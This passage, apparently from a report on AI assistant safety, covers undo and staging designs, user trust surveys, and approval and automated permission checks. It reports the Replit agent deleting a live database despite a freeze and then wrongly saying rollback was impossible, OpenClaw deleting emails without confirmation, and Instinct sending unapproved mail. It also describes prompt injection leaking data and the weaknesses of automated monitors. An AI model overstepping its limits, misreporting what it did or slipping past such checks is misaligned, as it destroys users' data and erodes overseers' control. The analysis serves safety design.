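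A staging copy applies the same idea to a whole task. The assistant works on what looks like the user's files, but the system keeps the assistant's changes separate until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that does this and also takes a snapshot after each command so the assistant can return to an earlier state. They tested it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on 11 tasks that looked routine but had destructive side effects, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11 tasks, and in eight of them the assistant noticed and reversed the damage itself.

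In the remaining three, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them as normal. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the assistant took for ordinary deployment. The user still had to review the changes, but accepting them all without looking would have made the damage permanent. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a person reviewing hundreds of changed files might well miss a deletion.

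On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS reduced how often Claude Code needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task, while the success rate stayed about the same (99% with YoloFS, 98% without). By reducing the number of questions, reversible designs can help preserve q for those that remain.

An undo log records each change with the information needed to reverse it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding assistant, OPENDEV, whose log lets a user reverse the latest file change with one command. The log covers only changes made through the assistant's own tools, so it can miss changes made by other programs the assistant runs. OPENDEV therefore also takes snapshots of the project. Lyu and colleagues had another AI build tools for managing a group of servers, and all 12 tools that changed something came with a working undo.

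Undoing an assistant's mistake can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated assistant change a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the snapshot from before the assistant's change. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that removed only the assistant's changes kept that work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person. A safe undo has to check for later changes, which a plain backup doesn't do.

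None of these designs can take back what has already left the system. Lyu and colleagues mark external email and payments as unrecoverable and hold them until other assistants whose work comes first have finished. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an assistant's own context, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. Deleting the conversation in which an assistant sent an email does not remove the email from the recipient's inbox. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that the ability to undo external effects such as payments was rarer still.

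Secrets need protection before the assistant reads them, so YoloFS asks for permission when a program tries to open a sensitive file. Visiting a web page can also disclose private information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a page prompts the assistant to check a tax credit by opening an address that contains the user's social security number. Opening the address sends the number to whoever runs the site, even though the assistant appears only to be reading a page.

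### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app by describing it to the assistant. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that the assistant was to change nothing, and by SaaStr's account he repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The assistant then ran database queries that returned nothing, and issued commands that wiped the data. Fortune (2025) reported that the assistant later wrote that it had panicked, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The loss was clearly large enough to justify asking Lemkin first, and he had told the assistant not to proceed without approval.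 The freeze limited what the assistant was authorised to do, but its permissions still allowed the deletion, and nothing in the software stopped the command.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the assistant said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

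About two months before the deletion, in May, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Replit's database supplier, announced that Replit's checkpoints now saved the database along with the code. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, also explained that a rollback reverses database changes and discards everything done after the checkpoint. The supplier typically kept the history for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the assistant and spent a week rebuilding the records by hand, the history could have expired, making the deletion permanent.

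Replit bore much of the responsibility because development and live use shared one database in its product, so an experiment could destroy real records. According to SaaStr, the assistant also had no access to Replit's own documentation on rollbacks. The user's side shared some of the blame, since nobody had checked whether development and live use had separate databases, and SaaStr itself raises the question of fault. Still, Lemkin had given the one instruction that should have prevented the loss, and a customer building an app without a developer could easily miss a flaw in the database set-up. Lemkin, who has since learned more about how AI makes things up, told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the assistant's claim. Users can protect themselves by checking the vendor's documentation before they accept that data is gone, and by keeping a copy that the assistant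 can't reach.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the assistant without it changing anything. By 1 August the assistant could consult Replit's documentation, according to a list of product changes by Palmer (2025), and a new screen made the two kinds of database easier to tell apart.

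SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases protects live data more than a planning mode does, because it removes the permission to destroy that data during development instead of adding another instruction. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the assistant now reads live data through a read-only copy. It can't delete live records through that copy, but it could still pass on what it reads to someone else, and a rollback couldn't undo that.

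## Trust: how users decide what to hand over

Jason Lemkin let Replit's assistant work on a live database. A few days later, the assistant told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin doubted it and tried one anyway. Most users must also decide how far to rely on an assistant, with little evidence about how it will perform.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the assistant act. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant and depends on how reliable and safe it is at the task. An employee may rely on an assistant they distrust because their employer offers no alternative, and a keen cook may trust an assistant to order food but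 still prefer to go to the market.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of calendar entries right but only 81% of insurance forms. A user who expects 90% for both is right on average but too wary about the calendar and too confident about the forms. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks such differences.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) defines over-reliance as using an assistant's work when it is wrong or worse than the user's own, and under-reliance as refusing its help when it would do better. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these "misuse" and "disuse". They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people involved. They argued that abuse can lead to misuse and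 disuse, so a user's over-reliance may begin with a vendor's design.

Refusing to delegate isn't always under-reliance. The bill-paying assistant that was right 99.9% of the time still lost its owner $4 per bill on average, so an owner with perfectly calibrated trust could reasonably turn it down.

### What people say they would hand over

A common claim is that people trust assistants to save time but not to do anything irreversible. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, the reviewer is happy for AI to find a better internet deal but sees signing up with a new provider as quite different.

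Surveys show a similar gap between people's comfort with AI that helps them and with AI that acts alone. In February 2026, HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity company, surveyed more than 2,400 Americans about travel. While 43% would be comfortable with an AI assistant booking for them if it asked for final approval before payment, only 12% would be if it booked within their budget and preferences without asking each time (PPC Land, 2026). Only 18% trusted AI to handle their payment details securely.

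In April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable with an AI agent spending "without your final approval", and 56% would not let one shop for them at all. An Ipsos survey in 15 countries, reported in *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026), asked people who had heard of AI tools which shopping tasks they had used them for or would consider using them for. Gartner (2026) found that few Americans would let AI decide even on everyday purchases such as household supplies.

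By contrast, in a poll for the marketing agency Croud, 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without approving the individual purchase, as reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026).

| Survey | People asked | Help with choosing | Acting with approval | Acting without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | 2,400+ Americans | 59% (compare prices) | 43% | 12% |
| Wilson | 7,954 people in 15 countries | 70% (research products) | – | 33% |
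| Gartner | 322 Americans | 31% (narrow choices of household supplies) | – | At most 11% |
| YouGov | 1,000 Americans | – | 24% | 10% (over $25) |
| ConsumerAffairs | 2,000+ Americans | – | – | 69% |

The Ipsos figures combine people who already use AI for the task with those who would consider it.

Differences in question wording could explain much of the range. Someone who would let an assistant reorder paper towels but never book a flight would count toward both Croud's 69% and the large majority who told HUMAN Security they would be uncomfortable with automatic travel booking. Croud's announcement gave no margin of error or detailed dates, and as a marketing agency it has an interest in a high number. HUMAN Security sells protection against automated traffic, so it has some interest in a low one. But YouGov's polls also found strong reluctance. In December 2025, 68% of 1,287 US adults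 said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they reviewed each action. In its British poll, 72% said they would not trust it to act without approval.

These surveys don't show that irreversibility is what puts people off, because paying also differs from comparing prices in that it spends money and exposes card details. A survey for RTB House, a marketing company, came closer to isolating the effect of irreversibility. Retail Dive reports that 42% of American millennials would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days, compared with about a third if they couldn't. Reversibility therefore seems to matter, but most millennials declined even with it. Price matters as well. Among 557 Americans who told Ipsos they would let AI buy some things, 71% chose a limit below $100.

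### What users do

Fewer people have delegated purchases than say they might. In the Ipsos survey, 9% had let AI buy items automatically. The share was 21% in China and 24% in India, but 2% to 4% in Japan, France, Germany, Canada and the UK. EY (2026), a consulting firm, similarly found that 10% of respondents worldwide had used agents to buy products. Both figures depend on what respondents remember and what they count as an agent.

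Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on direct records of use from Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, and from its API, which connects other companies' software to its models. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users let the assistant run or interrupted it. From the API, they took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers, but they could only study each call separately. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude estimate each call's risk and whether a person was involved.

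Claude Code asks users to approve its actions unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because what matters is whether they can intervene when necessary.

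That explanation is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. An interruption also does not show that a user would catch a dangerous action. Anthropic tested that separately with human reviewers in August 2026.

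In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

Those irreversible actions still number about 8,000. If people do keep control of irreversible actions, they should have approved nearly all 8,000. The overall averages can't show whether they did, because all 8,000 could be among the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement.

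The sample also leaves out most of what a household would delegate. Nearly half the API calls were for software development, where users can test the result before releasing it. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and Dots and Muse did not yet exist. Because the study sampled individual calls, a long job with many steps counts more heavily than a single purchase. Some of the riskiest calls appeared to come from security tests, and Claude had no data on any checks that a customer's staff made later.

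Growing trust may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic notes that some users may have just been changing the default to suit their preferences. People who disliked the assistant may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. The study shows that heavy users of a coding assistant approve fewer actions individually, but it doesn't show that people stop guarding their bank accounts.

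### Experiments on stakes and plans

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, for five tasks with invented documents. After each task, the students rated their trust and how much they wanted the assistant to ask before acting, both from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest (3.10) and the wish to be asked was highest (4.65) when the task was to write and send an email to a professor. The task with the highest stakes was to identify which version of an assignment to submit for a grade, yet trust there was 3.80 and the wish to be asked only 2.40. All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first. One acknowledged having told it to send the email but still expected to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets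 that the assistant acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well.

This is some of the best support for the common claim, but the sample was only 20 students from one department, and the email task differed from the assignment in several ways. The email reached another person, whereas for the assignment OpenClaw only recommended a file and left the student to submit it. Students also rated the email task less successful, at 3.70 compared with 4.80 for the assignment. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered most. Irreversibility can't explain every objection, because eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file, which they could delete.

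He et al. tested whether showing users a plan in advance helps them calibrate their trust. They ran the test with 248 people and six simulated tasks, including a credit card payment and a flight booking. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

In one task, the assistant had to make two currency trades worth thousands of dollars. Its plan put both trades into one step, so it carried out only one of them. Without edits to the plan, every attempt failed, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce the right result. For three other tasks with sound plans, the figure was 81% to 97%. In Lee and See's terms, these people's trust had very little resolution. People who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, but the correlation was modest, at −0.29.

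Letting people edit the plans did not improve their calibration. It raised the success rate for the currency trades from zero to only 10–13%, and some people damaged plans that had been correct. When the assistant carried out the plan by itself, letting people edit it lowered the success rate for setting an alarm from 95% to 75%. Checking individual actions helped more with planning a trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so today's assistants would make fewer of these mistakes. But a better model's mistakes may be just as hard to spot in a well-written plan.

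An AI's success at one task can also raise users' trust in it for another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested 240 people with a simulated AI that corrected grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. For every ten points higher that participants estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. As results came in, they changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. They relied on the AI more when they believed it was more accurate.

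Users may therefore trust an assistant to arrange travel because it corrects grammar well, even though it hasn't earned that trust. The students in the OpenClaw experiment nevertheless treated the email differently from their other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people carry a general sense of an assistant's competence from one task to another, but that how much control they want depends on the action.

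### What a thousand good purchases prove

In June 2026, Visa announced that ChatGPT would be able to shop and pay with users' Visa cards. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expected people to approve most purchases at first. After a thousand approvals, Forestell predicted, the agent would ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" (Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, report the remark.)

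By then the user would have good evidence about common failures. An assistant that gets one purchase in ten wrong has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing 100 without an error, but one that makes a disastrous purchase once in 1,000 times has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without a disaster. Checking takes effort every time, and during a good run it seems to achieve nothing. Users can therefore conclude from experience that checking is pointless before they have had much chance to see the rare failure it was meant to catch.

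To find the highest failure rate that 1,000 clean purchases leave plausible, let p be the chance that any one purchase goes wrong. If purchases are independent, the chance that all 1,000 go well is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. By the usual 95% standard, p is too high to be plausible once that chance falls below 5%. Solving

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

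The true rate may be far below 0.3%, but the user can't tell that from their own record. If failures occurred at that rate, a user who stopped checking should expect three in the next 1,000 purchases. That would hardly matter if the assistant were buying packs of paper towels, but three unwanted $600 flights would cost $1,800.

The earlier rule that an assistant should ask when pqL > c gives users a threshold, which is more useful than a yes or no. Suppose a user assumes a cautious 0.3% chance of error (p), would catch half the errors if asked (q), and puts the cost of an interruption at $1 (c). Checking is then worthwhile when the possible loss (L) exceeds about $670. The user could sensibly tell the agent to stop asking about groceries but keep asking about expensive flights.

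The rule of three applies only if the past purchases resemble the next one. If 990 were groceries and ten were flights, the failure rate for flights could plausibly be as high as 26%, even though all ten flight purchases succeeded. Even the grocery record could become outdated if the model changes. The record also counts only errors that the user would have noticed, so a thousand approvals given without looking are much weaker evidence than a thousand careful ones.

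Some people would relax much sooner. In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 31% said that one successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable moving toward autonomous agents, provided they had protections such as an instant override. By the same 95% standard, one success doesn't rule out a failure rate as high as 95%.

The vendor has far better evidence because it can combine all its customers' records. If its assistant invites users to stop checking, the vendor should therefore tell them how often the current version fails at that kind of purchase.

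### How vendors shape trust

Default settings determine how much an assistant can do before the user has thought about trust. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of assistants' technical and safety features, notes that Claude Code can only read files by default and needs explicit approval to edit them or run commands. A user who turns approvals off bears some responsibility for that choice, but the vendor decides which choices to offer. The OpenClaw students wanted to be asked about emails but not about file searches, which a single switch for all approvals doesn't allow. The agreement between Visa and OpenAI includes more specific controls, such as spending caps and limits on which merchants the agent can use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

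Marketing can change how much users trust an assistant without changing the assistant itself. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026) reports a poll for Visa in which 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. Some of that increase is reasonable, because Visa monitors fraud and has rules for disputes. But Visa's security doesn't make an assistant any better at choosing what to buy. Forestell presents the low figure as a "trust gap" for the industry to close, although some of the people who said no may have judged the risk correctly.

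An assistant's tone matters too. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the metaphors used to describe an AI system can shape what people expect of it and how they behave. OpenAI's comparison of dots to a chief of staff may lead users to expect sound judgement as well as speed. In the Ipsos research, 57% of the Americans who would let AI buy things for them wanted to see its reasoning for every recommendation. However, results from He and colleagues suggest that a plausible explanation can win undeserved trust.

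Vendors can also use the assistant's behaviour to help users calibrate their trust. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gives users some warning that a task is harder. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

Greater trust in an assistant is often good for the vendor's business, whether or not that trust is warranted. Wilson reports that shoppers who use Walmart's assistant, Sparky, build baskets 35% larger than shoppers who use ordinary search do. The sales figures alone don't show whether Sparky's users were glad to find the extra items or had stopped checking what it suggested.

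Many people expect vendors to bear much of the responsibility. When HUMAN Security asked who should be responsible if an AI booking error cost money or disrupted a trip, 40% chose the company that built the AI, 20% the user and 19% shared responsibility. Among those who favoured sharing it, 83% included the AI company and 72% the user.

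## Approval: what a user's consent can and cannot do

The simplest argument for holding a user responsible for an assistant's costly mistake is that the user approved the action. Approval is a user's consent to one proposed action or plan before the assistant carries it out, and the argument rests on four premises:

1. The user saw the action.
2. The user understood what it would do.
3. The user could have refused.
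4. The user had time to judge.

When all four premises are true, the argument is strong. Someone who reads "Pay $600 for a non-refundable flight on 4 March", checks a calendar and presses "yes" has made a decision, and it would be odd to make the vendor pay for the ticket if the user got the date wrong. But a record of the click shows only that somebody pressed a button, not whether any of the premises was true.

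### Seeing and understanding the action

One approval can cover many later actions that the user never sees. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow a type of command to run without asking again. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command. Another 43% had a rule allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do things like delete a folder. A user who wrote such a rule to run one harmless script has technically approved everything the assistant later writes in Python.

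Website sign-ins raise a similar problem for dots. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that after the user approves a saved login once, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The user has agreed to let the dot into the site, but not necessarily to everything it might do there.

Users can also read a prompt without being able to tell what approving it would do. For example, the command `git reset --hard` discards any changes a developer hasn't yet saved to the project's history. It is harmless when there are no such changes but can destroy a day's work when there are, and the prompt looks identical in both cases. Users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both, according to OpenAI's account of an automated reviewer for its coding assistant, Codex (Trębacz,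 Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

If a letting agency has two tenants named J. Patel, even an expert user couldn't tell which one is meant by a screen that reads "Send the statement to J. Patel?" The vendor decides whether the screen includes the tenant's address.

### Refusing, and having time to judge

A user can nearly always press "no", but this may stop the work. In its default mode, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and waits for the user's approval whenever it needs to do something outside it. Many of these requests are mundane. If a user leaves a job running overnight and finds that it stopped after ten minutes to wait for approval, they have a good reason to approve everything in advance next time. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by the restrictions switch to a mode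 with no enforced limits. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

A vendor can make it easier for users to refuse a request by building an assistant that can then find another way to do the job. When OpenAI's automated reviewer turned down a request from Codex, Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases.

Users also have limited time to review prompts. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Reviewing 100 prompts would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, but just over three minutes at two seconds each. Although users choose how long to spend on each prompt, the vendor largely determines how many they receive.

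### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company thinks this contrast suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Plans are also judged on more than safety, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way. The 39% does show that users engage with plans, but finding out whether they notice dangerous commands would require a test that includes some.

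### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but nobody told them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

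People stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

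Using both the check and human approval would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, because people caught just 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps some commands were harder for both people and the check to identify as dangerous.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. These figures can serve as q, the catch rate in the rule that an assistant should ask when pqL > c. If the chance of error (p) is 1% and an interruption costs the user $1 (c), a catch rate of 13.6% makes asking worthwhile only when the error would cost more than about $735 (L). At a catch rate of 5%, the threshold rises to $2,000.

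The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. People who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Coding commands are harder to read than a request to send an email, so the results may not apply to household errands. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to make the automated check the default.

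In real use, people who were supposed to review each action also let serious harm through. For May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects could explain part of the gap.

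A defender of the argument from approval could fairly criticize the 910 testers for failing to read the danger on the screen. But the design is also at fault, because a vendor that knows six in seven professionals will miss a clearly dangerous command can foresee that its customers will too.

### How an automated check works

An automated check uses a separate model to review an action before the software carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

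1. Actions that only read go straight through, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", examines everything else. It makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
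4. If it still blocks the action, the assistant receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations so that the assistant can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. This avoids a weakness that UK AI Security Institute researchers warned about, where a monitor accepts a model's bad reasons for an attack. Anthropic also removes the web pages and files the assistant has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions there. But without them, if the assistant proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the assistant looked up the job's number or made it up.

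A separate filter scans outside material for planted instructions and warns the assistant about anything suspicious. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three Claude models with these protections on. Without them, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models.

The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases,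 it gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action. People who argue from a user's approval can easily make the same mistake of treating consent to one action as consent to another.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has similar limits. In tests on invented cases, it blocked 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of attacks designed to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can miss damage done inside. A model hiding its intentions could also write a request that looks harmless.

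### What changes when the check is the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and small teams. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Users who had set their own default could keep it.

Making the check the default gives the vendor more design responsibility, because the vendor now decides which risky actions go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic also chose how cautious the check should be. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower review cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, or from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but raised misses to 17%. Many users would probably make the same choice, since an assistant that keeps stopping drives people to turn off its protections.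 But with the check as the default, Anthropic makes that choice for them, and it can't say the user approved an overreaching action that the check let through.

The vendor can also improve the check for everyone at once, which no single user can do by reading carefully. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system for two weeks and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

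Users still have some responsibility. They can configure which servers and services the check trusts, add actions it must never allow, or go back to manual approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who knows this and relies on the check alone to protect a customer database has chosen to take a risk. That is harder to say of a user who never saw the advice, which comes at the end of a long announcement.

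On company plans, an administrator can set the default for all staff or turn the check off. Anthropic has promised to email administrators before it changes their organisation's default. An administrator who accepts the new setting makes a design decision for colleagues who may not know about it.

### The rules for dots

OpenAI divides the actions of a dot, its always-on agent, by risk. When a dot does research nobody asked for, it uses read-only tools, so it can't send messages or change anything in connected apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Actions that follow from the research go through a separate check. The user must approve purchases and sign-ins with a saved login, and only the user can change a password. Users can also set their preferences in Custom Rules.

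| | Dots | Claude Code with the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read-only tools for unprompted research | Allowed without a check |
| Changing things | Separate check before follow-up actions | Allowed inside the project, checked elsewhere |
| Needs the user's approval | Purchases and signing in with saved logins, among other things | Only after repeated blocks, or when Claude chooses to ask |
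| Left to the user | Changing passwords | Sending code or secrets to outsiders |

The products differ mainly in when they ask for the user's attention. Dots ask for approval of actions that most people understand and care about, such as spending money, signing in to a website or requesting a refund. Claude Code calls on the user mainly when it has run into trouble. Both approaches should produce fewer prompts than asking about everything, so users should be more likely to read the ones they get.

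The published figures for Codex don't measure how well the check on dots works. A coding assistant usually works on files that a developer can restore, but a dot may send a message to the user's landlord that the user may not be able to take back.

OpenAI's product for organisations has a more cautious default. Assistants that staff build must ask before every action that changes something in a connected app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business*. Depending on the app, the organisation can switch this to "Never ask" or choose which actions need approval. An employer that picks "Never ask" for outgoing email can't later argue that its staff approved each message.

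### A limit in words and a limit in software

A user can require confirmation before anything is deleted either by telling the assistant in conversation or by using a setting in the software. The two may feel the same to the user, but the instruction works only if the model follows it each time, whereas the software can hold every deletion until the user presses a button, whatever the model produces.

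On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, posted that the open-source assistant OpenClaw had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm actions first. Yue had to rush to stop it by hand, according to *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox* (Pring, 2026).

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the assistant had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one was too big. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. When a session exceeds that limit, the software replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes the summary left out the instruction to confirm.

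That account is plausible but unconfirmed. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" found in the assistant's files, but wasn't sure whether any remained. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*).

If Yue is right, the assistant deleted the mail even though Yue had withheld approval. Yue's mistake was to rely on a test with a small inbox, which couldn't show how the assistant would behave with a large one. But Yue works on AI safety, and few other users would know that a long session can erase an instruction. The software's designers could have preserved the instruction word for word when the session was summarized, or required the user to press a button before the assistant deleted anything.

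Software limits are crude. A rule that holds every deletion for approval treats a tenancy agreement and a pizza coupon alike, and a user who must confirm 400 coupon deletions will soon stop reading the requests. "Ask me before you delete anything from my landlord" is a better rule, but something has to work out which messages it covers. With an automated check, software makes sure that the check runs every time, but a model still makes the judgement and can get it wrong. It is sensible to use fixed limits for the few actions that would do the most damage and automated checks for the rest. OpenAI does something like this in Codex, where requests to operate another app on the user's computer still go directly to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

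The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records a report by Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, that an assistant called Instinct had sent an innocuous email from Stanton's account without checking first. Stanton then disconnected the account. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," Stanton wrote, as quoted in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

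Stanton had connected the mailbox, so Instinct had permission to send. Treating that connection as general approval of whatever Instinct sent would erase the difference between permission and authority. It would also leave little point in asking for approval, since every user of an email assistant has connected a mailbox.

Withdrawing consent can be difficult too. The AI Downside reports that another tester, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from a Google account and still received a summary of the inbox hours later. The assistant said it had stored copies of the emails. If so, disconnecting the account stopped Instinct from collecting more mail but did not delete what it had already collected.

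### The moral crumple zone

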